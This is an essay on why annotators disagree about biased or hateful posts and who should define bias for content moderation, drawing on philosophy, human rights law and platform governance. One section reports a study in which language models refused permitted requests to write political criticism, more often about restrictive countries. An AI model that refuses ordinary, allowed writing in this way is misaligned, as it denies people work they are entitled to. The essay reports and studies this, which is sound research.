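Researchers would need to rule out more ordinary explanations for a dispute about a post before concluding that the post has no correct label. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues sorted disagreements about offensive tweets by cause, distinguishing annotators' subjectivity from sloppiness and missing context. The table shows how researchers could test each explanation.

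| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People use "biased" differently | Give everyone the same detailed definition | They disagree much less |
| People know different facts | Explain the slang, the history and the situation | They change their labels |
| People set different thresholds | Ask them to rank posts as well as label them | Their rankings match but their labels don't |
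| People label carelessly | Ask them to label the same posts again later | They contradict themselves about as often as one another |
| No fact settles the matter | Do all of the above | They still disagree |

The last result would not be conclusive, since it could also mean that a fact exists but nobody can discover it.

Annotators may disagree because they give a label different meanings. Detailed instructions often reduce disagreement, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a smaller pilot on comments from Malta. One group of annotators answered yes or no, using the definition of hate speech in Maltese criminal law, while another answered a series of more specific questions. When the researchers converted the second group's answers into yes or no, agreement was higher, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.54. Some of the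 disagreement evidently came from the way the question was asked. But *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement is common even with detailed guidelines.

If annotators agree once they share a definition, that doesn't prove their original dispute was merely verbal. An annotator can apply the IHRA definition of antisemitism correctly and still think it is a bad one. Arguments over what a word should mean, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiations, can have practical consequences, because the definition a platform adopts may determine which posts it removes.

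Most Australian annotators did not label a post containing a British slur for Travellers as hate, but many of them may not have known the word. If they changed their labels after learning what it meant, their original disagreement with British annotators would not be evidence about whether a correct label exists.

Annotators may disagree because they apply different thresholds, and the words that HateXplain's annotators highlighted fit this explanation. Muhumuza and colleagues found that when one annotator labeled a post "hateful" and another labeled it "offensive," their highlighted words overlapped about as much as those of pairs who chose the same label. The researchers acknowledge, though, that three annotators per post are too few to rule out error.

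If people disagree about labels because they use different thresholds, their disagreement would support only the claim that posts near the border between offensive and hateful have no correct label. Posts far from the border could still have one, just as a man of two metres is tall even though no exact height separates tall people from everyone else.

Carelessness can cause annotators to disagree. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring how consistently each annotator labels the same text on different occasions. Suppose two annotators share the same view of every post, but each accidentally chooses the wrong label 3% of the time. Each would contradict their own earlier label on about 6% of posts (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), and they would contradict each other equally often. If they instead contradicted each other on 30% of posts, accidents could explain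 only a small part of the disagreement.

This test has limits because people may remember their earlier answers, and somebody who has misunderstood the guidelines will repeat the same mistake. A careful annotator may also answer inconsistently because a post is ambiguous.

### Departing from a standard and doing wrong

The argument from disagreement is more convincing for some meanings of "biased" than for others. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, warn that people use "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as a criticism, which confuses debates about algorithms. They define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. In this sense, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is biased without wronging anyone.

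In a related account from a 2022 book, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. When the word is used as a criticism, the norm must be genuine, meaning it has real authority and isn't just a convention. A judge who favours defendants of one race departs from a genuine norm of impartiality, whereas a loaded die departs only from the standard set by a fair die.

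*Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who always misapplies the same rule, against both teams equally, departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. A detector that missed half of the hate speech against every group would be a similar case. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, disputes whether "bias" has a separate sense that implies no criticism.

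Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes a rival account that she and Louise Antony defend. On their view, a bias is whatever leads a person or system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, interprets shading on the assumption that light comes from above. This bias is usually helpful, so their account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones. It also implies that no detector can be unbiased, because every detector has to make assumptions about what a writer meant.

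These distinctions separate the question of whether the accountant post breaks a rule against tying traits to religious groups from the moral questions of whether it wrongs Jews and whether a rule should forbid it. The first question usually has a correct answer, even if people dislike the rule. The argument from disagreement mainly challenges the idea that moral questions like these have correct answers.

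### What "wrongfully biased" could mean

Philosophers who think that moral claims can be true disagree about what makes them true. The table applies four views to the accountant post.

| View | "This post is wrongfully biased" means | If one annotator says yes and another says no |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | "I disapprove of this post" | Both can be right |
| Cultural relativism | The post violates the norms of a particular culture | Both can be right if they belong to different cultures |
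| Contextualism | The post violates the standard that applies in this conversation | Both can be right if they are applying different standards |
| Objectivism | The post wrongs Jews, whatever anyone thinks of it | At most one is right |

If subjectivism is right, a dataset of labels is an opinion survey, and a majority vote shows only which attitude is more common. The usual objection is that subjectivism makes real disagreements disappear, because a person who says "I disapprove" and another who says "I don't" haven't contradicted each other. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. That choice suits subjectivism, but an objectivist would say that some of the labels are wrong.

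The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes relativism as the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. Under this view, correct labels exist but differ between cultures. Annotators should then report their culture's norms instead of their own opinions. An Indian annotator who personally disliked praise for being positive might have to label it harmless. But a Dalit who objects to an insult that most people in her society accept would be wrong by definition. Relativists also have to say which culture counts when a post crosses borders or a person belongs to several cultures.

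According to contextualism, the standard for calling something "biased" depends on the conversation. The word might mean one thing in a discussion of what a bank's chatbot may say and another in a discussion of stand-up comedy. A label would be incomplete unless the dataset also recorded which standard the annotator had in mind. Two people who applied different standards would not contradict each other, even if they felt that they disagreed.

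Some relativists avoid this result by holding that two people can disagree about the same claim without either making a mistake, because its truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Others say that the two people's attitudes conflict even if their statements don't.

Objectivists treat annotators' labels as evidence of the correct label, and that evidence could be wrong even if all the annotators agree. They therefore have to explain how anyone could discover the correct label. They can still accept that the same words should be labeled differently in different countries, because even if it is wrong everywhere to express contempt for a group, the words that express it can differ from place to place.

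Labels alone can't show which of these views is right, because all four are compatible with the same pattern of disagreement.

### Is bias an essentially contested concept?

Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some disputes are reasonable even though they never end. His examples were disputes over art, democracy, social justice and what it means to live a Christian life. He imagined a championship, in a game like skittles, that has no scores or judges. One team specialises in fast bowling, another in accurate bowling, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. No general rule can decide between the supporters, but they are all arguing about the same game.

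Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. Bias meets some of them better than others:

1. **The word credits something with a valued achievement.** "Biased" does the opposite, so it fails this condition as written. Treating groups fairly is a valued achievement, so "fair" passes.
2. **The achievement has several parts.** Speaking fairly about a group could involve accuracy, respect, good intentions and avoiding harm.
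3. **People can rank the parts differently.** Some scholars think the main fault of stereotypes is that they are false, and others that they sustain oppression.
4. **Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict.** Reclaimed slurs are an example.
5. **Each side knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their reasons.** This is true of the people who wrote the rival definitions of antisemitism. It is probably not true of a crowdworker with a few seconds per post.
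6. **All sides trace their use to an example whose authority they accept.** Gallie allowed this to be a loose tradition, such as the long history of revolts against inequality behind "democracy". The movements against slavery and segregation could play this role for "fairness", but someone who defends caste hierarchy might not accept their authority.
7. **Competition between the uses plausibly helps the achievement to develop.** The authors of the Nexus Document tried to improve on earlier accounts of double standards towards Israel. But Gallie worried that rivalry over "democracy" might only inflame conflicts, and the same could be true here.

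Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, in which people use one word for different things without realising it. Fairness to groups therefore looks most like a contested concept when the people arguing share a history of opposing discrimination. Communities without such a shared history may mean different things by "bias".

Gallie's account of contested concepts doesn't imply that every use of them is equally good. He argued that a point can have logical force even for people it doesn't convert, and can give a wavering person a good reason to change sides. For example, INSS's objection about selective opposition to ethnic nationalism could reasonably move an undecided person towards a broader definition of antisemitism without settling the dispute for everyone. People often can't stay neutral, as Gallie pointed out, and a platform has to either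 keep a post or remove it.

### Is hate speech different from offence?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that researchers see too much subjectivity in hate speech because they confuse hate speech with offence. Offence is a personal reaction, and only the person who feels it knows how strong it is. Racism, sexism and other "isms" are based on stereotypes that a whole society shares. Researchers can catalogue these stereotypes, and people recognise them even when they don't believe them. They conclude that treating judgements about sexism as matters of taste ignores the social conditions that make sexism harmful.

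On this account, two women can disagree about how offensive "Women need to be protected" is without affecting whether it expresses a sexist stereotype. A reader may also refuse to call the statement sexist because they agree with it and don't want to seem sexist. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and recording offence separately. They also recommend choosing annotators with relevant expertise or lived experience, because they attribute some disagreement to differences in people's ability to recognise prejudice.

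Their position is a form of cultural relativism, since they say that a statement's "cultural and temporal context" determines whether it expresses an ism. They also separate labeling a post from deciding how to moderate it. A post can be hateful and still belong in an academic discussion, so a platform couldn't decide what to do from a correct label alone.

The best reply is that offence and hate are different, but distinguishing them does not remove the disagreement about hate. Annotators also disagree about whether a text contains a stereotype, and containing one is a poor test of hate speech. "I hate immigrants" expresses hatred without a stereotype, and a post may quote a stereotype in order to condemn it.

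Lived experience doesn't settle which label is correct either, as the disagreement over reclaimed slurs in Chance and colleagues' study suggests. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough, and that it may be impossible to know which annotators are competent to recognise every case. Testing their competence would require posts whose correct labels were already known, but those labels are in dispute.

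Röttger and colleagues' experiment roughly tests whether people agree more about hate than about their own reactions to it. Annotators given a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than those who reported their personal feelings. Cercas Curry and colleagues could answer that neither group was asked specifically about stereotypes. In a fairer test, the same people would judge the same posts twice, saying how offended they were and whether each post expressed a stereotype common in their society.

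## Who should decide what counts as bias?

Nobody has a good claim to decide every case. A court can rule on incitement to violence, but it will never hear a case about a post complimenting a Jewish accountant. The company running the service has to deal with that post within seconds, yet its users didn't elect it. Defining bias and deciding what happens to a biased post are also separate jobs, and the same people needn't do both.

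### The company

A company can defend its authority on practical grounds. Its staff can see how abuse changes across the service, revise a rule in a day, and act on millions of posts that will never reach a court. The company can also appeal to freedom of association. A forum for Catholic parents and a forum for stand-up comedians may reasonably want different rules, and people who dislike one forum can use the other. This argument weakens as a service grows, because a shopkeeper whose customers are all on Facebook can't easily leave.

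Critics in South Asia argue that Meta has used its authority badly. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from a network of digital rights groups, recalls the anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018. Consultants hired by Meta found that Facebook then had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala. In India in 2024, Meta approved 14 of 22 advertisements submitted in an investigation of hateful content about Muslims. These are mostly failures of enforcement, and a better definition would not have prevented them. But APC also cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that the company was reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's ruling party. A company with business interests in a country may apply even a sound definition selectively.

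Meta's answer is the Oversight Board, which traces its creation, in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, to an acknowledgement inside Facebook that executives should not make such decisions alone. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, it decided that Meta should remove a deepfake video for hate speech against refugees. It can only make recommendations about Meta's rules, and Meta must answer these but need not follow them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board also relies on Meta for funding, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

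The Oversight Board is now studying the use of language models in moderation. In March 2026 its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, worried in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* about models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at their core. On October 1 the Board asked for public comments, which it will combine with what it learned from confidential access to Meta's system. It plans to issue guidance for the whole industry but does not appear to have done so by early December. The call for comments lists six topics, including appeals, audits and languages with little training data, but none is about who should write the definitions that the models apply.

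The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, would leave companies in charge but limit how they use automation. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) makes eight proposals on its behalf. Software should help human moderators rather than replace them, people should decide appeals, and companies should regularly audit their systems for bias. Lawmakers should neither require automated moderation nor dictate design choices that favour particular speech. These proposals would make it easier to challenge a company's definition of bias, but the company would still choose it. Meta is going against the first proposal by replacing human reviewers with language models.

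### National law

Elected legislators have a mandate that companies lack, and voters can remove them from office. Independent courts hear both sides and publish their reasons. In a 2019 United Nations report, David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that states make companies liable for hate speech only when such a court orders it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how governments "from Türkiye to Vietnam" have exploited the debate about platform regulation to make companies censor government critics. Vague laws are a problem in democracies too. Kaye criticised Germany's criminal code for apparently leaving "incite" and "hatred" undefined, while another German law threatened companies with large fines for failing to remove what the code banned.

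Language models may also extend the effect of such laws beyond a country's borders. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about permissive ones. Although the requests came from Australia and the models ran mainly on servers in the United States, Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and mentioned the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine why the models refused. It tested writing, not moderation, so the results don't show whether these models would flag other people's criticism of the king.

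Supporters of national law can reply that these are arguments for better laws and independent courts. A platform can also hide a post only in the country where it is illegal. But the law settles few of the disputes about bias. Hardly any court would punish someone for telling a disabled person "It's amazing how positive you are!", so a platform that follows the law still needs its own definition of ableism. *Automation in Moderation* argues that some laws even expand companies' authority over speech by encouraging platforms to screen posts automatically.

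### Articles 19 and 20

International human rights law offers a standard that no single government or company controls. Its main text on speech is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966). Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas. States may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20 requires states to ban the promotion of hatred based on nationality, race or religion if it amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence".

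Lawyers turn Article 19 into a three-part test, which also applies to bans under Article 20. A restriction must be clear and public (legality), serve one of the listed aims (legitimacy), and do no more than that aim requires (necessity and proportionality). For example, a platform's ban on all posts that compare ethnic groups to animals is fairly clear and protects other people's rights, but it would also remove a historian's post quoting Nazi propaganda. An exception for quotation would restrict less speech, so the ban fails the third part. The Board used similar reasoning when it advised Meta to end its blanket ban on "shaheed".

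ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, argues that human rights provide a universal baseline that companies, regulators and civil society can share. A common objection is that governments wrote these standards to apply to themselves. San Martín (2023), in *Meta’s Oversight Board*, notes that human rights law originally protected individuals from states. Kaye accepts that companies don't have governments' obligations, but argues that they influence speech so much that they should ask the same questions as governments.

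Governments don't fully agree on the standard either. The United States ratified the Covenant but refused to let Article 20 limit speech that its constitution protects. The UN committee that interprets the Covenant considers blasphemy laws incompatible with it unless they meet the conditions of Article 20, but several countries that ratified it still have such laws.

### Could a detector apply the Rabat test?

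Article 20 doesn't specify when hateful speech becomes incitement. Experts convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) adopted the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which proposes a six-part test for criminal cases. According to *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide, a statement should meet all six parts before it counts as a crime.

Suppose someone posts "Time to clean up Market Street" in a town where most of the shopkeepers on that street are Muslim.

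| Part of the test | What a court would consider | What a detector would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Who keeps the shops, and whether there has been trouble |
| Speaker | The author's standing with the audience | Whether he leads a local movement or sweeps the street |
| Intent | Whether he meant to incite | Whether he was thinking of Muslims or litter |
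| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | The text, which it has |
| Extent | How far the post spread, and whether readers could act on it | How many people saw it, and whether they live nearby |
| Likelihood | Whether an attack was reasonably probable | What those readers are likely to do |

A platform could give a language model context such as the author's earlier posts, the number of views and local news reports, but intent and likelihood would still be hard to judge. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes a checklist-based detector and notes that intent is rarely observable. The detector relies instead on whether a post can reasonably be read as endorsing hostility, and on whether a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel attacked, threatened or demeaned. This substitute is workable, but it differs from the Rabat Plan's test, under which recklessness is not enough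 for incitement. A careless joke would not meet the Plan's intent requirement even if it frightened every Muslim in town.

Incitement is also rare, so even an accurate detector would be unreliable. Suppose 10 posts in a million meet all six parts of the Rabat test, and a detector finds 9 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,000 harmless posts along with the 9, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The detector could still help by selecting posts for people to review. *Hate speech severity assessment*, a scale that the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) derived from the Rabat test, says these reviewers need a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics.

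Automated decisions can also conflict with the requirement of legality, which is meant to let people know in advance what they may say. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports the results of training the same language models repeatedly while changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The resulting versions gave conflicting toxicity labels to 34% of statements, including 38% of those about race and 20% of those expressing hatred of women or men. A user whose post was removed because of the choice of seed could not have avoided the removal by reading the rules.

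Even a detector that applied the Rabat test perfectly would miss most of what people call bias. The Rabat Plan distinguishes between criminal speech, speech that may justify a civil or administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no penalty but raises concerns about tolerance. The accountant post belongs, at most, in the third category. Article 20 doesn't mention sex, disability or sexual orientation, so a policy on ableism would have to rely on Article 19, which allows restrictions that protect other people's rights. Human rights law can therefore help a company decide what it may do about a biased post, but it doesn't define bias.

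### Should anyone restrict hateful speech?

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) is an influential defence of restricting hate speech. Waldron argues that members of a decent society need an assurance that others accept them as equals, so that they can work, shop and send their children to school without fighting for their place. Hateful posters and pamphlets undermine this assurance for their targets and show other bigots that they are not alone. Waldron wants to protect people's dignity, meaning their basic social standing, rather than their feelings. He would not ban speech merely because it offends, so mockery of a prophet would remain legal, while a sign reading "No Muslims here" might not.

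The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009) that bans on hate speech make other laws less legitimate. Consider a landlord who wants to turn away Black tenants but is forbidden to by law. Dworkin thought that a democracy may force him to obey only if he had a fair chance to argue against the law, however hateful his argument. Jeremy Waldron replies that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a narrow ban on vilifying people reduces it only slightly because the landlord can still oppose the law in milder terms. Dworkin's supporters can answer that some opponents object to the law because they hold these tenants in contempt, and that they can't make that argument in milder terms.

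Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a more practical case in *HATE* (2018). She argues that no wording can separate hateful speech from strong opinion clearly enough, and that officials tend to use the resulting discretion against minorities and dissidents. She would punish threats and intentional incitement to imminent violence, and answer the rest with more speech. The Rabat experts partly support her worry. They found that authorities often ignored real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. But they recommended making such laws clearer rather than abolishing them.

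Some of these arguments apply to platforms better than others. Dworkin's argument is about the state's right to use force, which a company doesn't have. Strossen's fits automated moderation well, because a detector can apply a vague definition millions of times a day. Waldron's is strongest for public posts that many people see. It gives little reason to block a chatbot answer that only one person will read.

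### The people a post targets

Members of the targeted group often know things that outsiders don't, which is one reason to give them authority. Feminist philosophers developed this idea as standpoint theory, which holds that people disadvantaged by a social hierarchy are better placed to understand how it works. Miranda Fricker added in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that prejudice leads listeners to give some speakers too little credibility. If annotators doubt disabled people's reports of ableism out of prejudice, a majority vote will repeat the injustice.

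In its submission to the Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the caption "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. Somebody who follows antisemitic slang would recognise this at once, but a detector or an outsider might identify only a drink. CyberWell also asks for equal enforcement against accounts with large followings, and for moderation of usernames and audio as well as posts.

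The group a post targets may know better than anyone what harm it does, but that knowledge isn't enough to decide what to do about it. Removing the post also affects its author and readers, whose interests the targeted group doesn't know best.

It is also unclear who speaks for the group. Jewish organisations and scholars support rival definitions of antisemitism, and annotators from the same community disagreed about reclaimed slurs. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warned in a 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, that the people invited to speak for a marginalised group are often its most advantaged members. An organisation with paid staff can answer a consultation in English within weeks, but most of the people it represents can't.

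Defenders of group authority can partly answer this objection by surveying a random sample of members instead of a few organisations, and by publishing the minority's view along with the majority's. They could also ask for less than a final say. A group might have the right to add coded terms to a list and send suspicious posts to a human reviewer, but not to remove posts.

### Local communities and users' own filters

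Local communities can also claim relevant knowledge. *Lost in Localization* (2025) lists harms for Singapore with local examples and separates hate into two levels. It classes "Malays are always late" as discriminatory and "Burn their temple" as hate speech because the second calls for harm. A local majority can still impose its norms on minorities, but an operator could reduce this risk by blocking calls for harm everywhere and letting users choose whether to see derogatory remarks.

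The social network Bluesky, for example, lets users subscribe to independent services that label posts, then choose whether to hide posts with a given label, put them behind a warning or show them. A feminist group and a free speech group could therefore run different labelling services, and neither would have to accept the other's definition of bias. Bluesky's own moderators still remove some material for everyone.

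Even filters that users can adjust rely on someone else's definitions. In 2021 Intel showed Bleep, software that filtered voice chat in games and had sliders for categories such as misogyny and racism. A player could set racism to "none", "some", "most" or "all". Many people found choosing "some racism" absurd, and Intel still had to decide what its software counted as racism at each setting.

Whether people want personal moderation settings depends partly on whom they are worried about. Shagun Jhaver and Amy Zhang surveyed 984 American adults for *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023). Supporters of free speech tended to prefer personal settings for hate speech, while people who thought hate speech had bad effects on others tended to prefer rules for the whole platform.

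Their preference makes sense, because a filter can hide the post about Market Street from a Muslim shopkeeper but not from the people who might attack his shop. It also can't give him the assurance Waldron describes, since he knows that his neighbours can still read what he has hidden. Filters work best for speech that mainly harms the reader, such as patronising praise.

### Public forums

People who will not accept a definition of bias from a company, a court or an interest group might accept one from a fair sample of the public. Facebook tried a simpler version of this idea by letting users vote on changes to its governing documents. The result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them rejected a package of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the roughly 300 million required, so Facebook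 adopted the changes.

Later forums replaced mass voting with discussion. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups online, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Support for letting platforms record video in members-only spaces rose from about 60% to about 70%. The shift suggests discussion can change opinions, but Meta chose the subject and didn't have to follow the results.

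In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the principles that won broad support. This model showed less bias than one trained on the company's own principles in a test covering nine kinds of social bias, and it performed about as well on language and mathematics. But the final list left out proposals that divided people, including one to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Keeping only the points people agree on leaves out the questions that make bias hard to define.

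Forums also need participants who can speak freely. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the Board's warning that letting users worldwide add context to other people's posts could cause harm in repressive countries and conflict zones. A forum on hate speech could have similar problems if the people with the most to say were afraid to take part.

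### Where the positions part

A single standard for bias protects people whose neighbours despise them, because a local majority can't vote it away, while separate standards protect people from distant authorities that misunderstand them. Some of this conflict disappears if one standard covers calls for harm and communities or users decide about the rest, as in the Singaporean example. People would still disagree about what else the common standard should cover. A Dalit activist might want it to include contempt based on caste, while somebody who follows Strossen would limit it to threats, incitement and little else.

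Courts, human rights lawyers and targeted groups claim the authority to define bias because of what they know, while legislatures, user filters and public forums rely on people's agreement. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, a survey experiment by Christina Pan and colleagues (2022), found that American Facebook users considered decisions by expert panels more legitimate than decisions by juries of users or by algorithms. But whether users agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it, so a fair procedure may do little to win over people who disagree with the outcome.

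**Which error is worse.** EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, presumably meaning that 77% of the deletions were mistakes. APC's main concern is what Meta left up, such as the hatred that preceded the flight of more than 700,000 Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017. Two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about how sure a platform must be before it acts. If the only choice is to remove a post or leave it up, removal does less expected harm when:

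probability that the post is a violation > W / (W + M)

How likely a post should be to break the rules before it is removed depends on how the harm of removing a harmless post compares with the harm of missing a violation. Someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad would remove posts with more than a 20% chance of being a violation, while someone who thinks a wrongful removal is four times as bad would set the threshold at 80%. They can disagree about this without either of them misunderstanding the definition. The right threshold may also differ between places, since a missed post can do more damage in a town where a riot is likely, and a wrongful removal can do more where the government has already silenced the newspapers.
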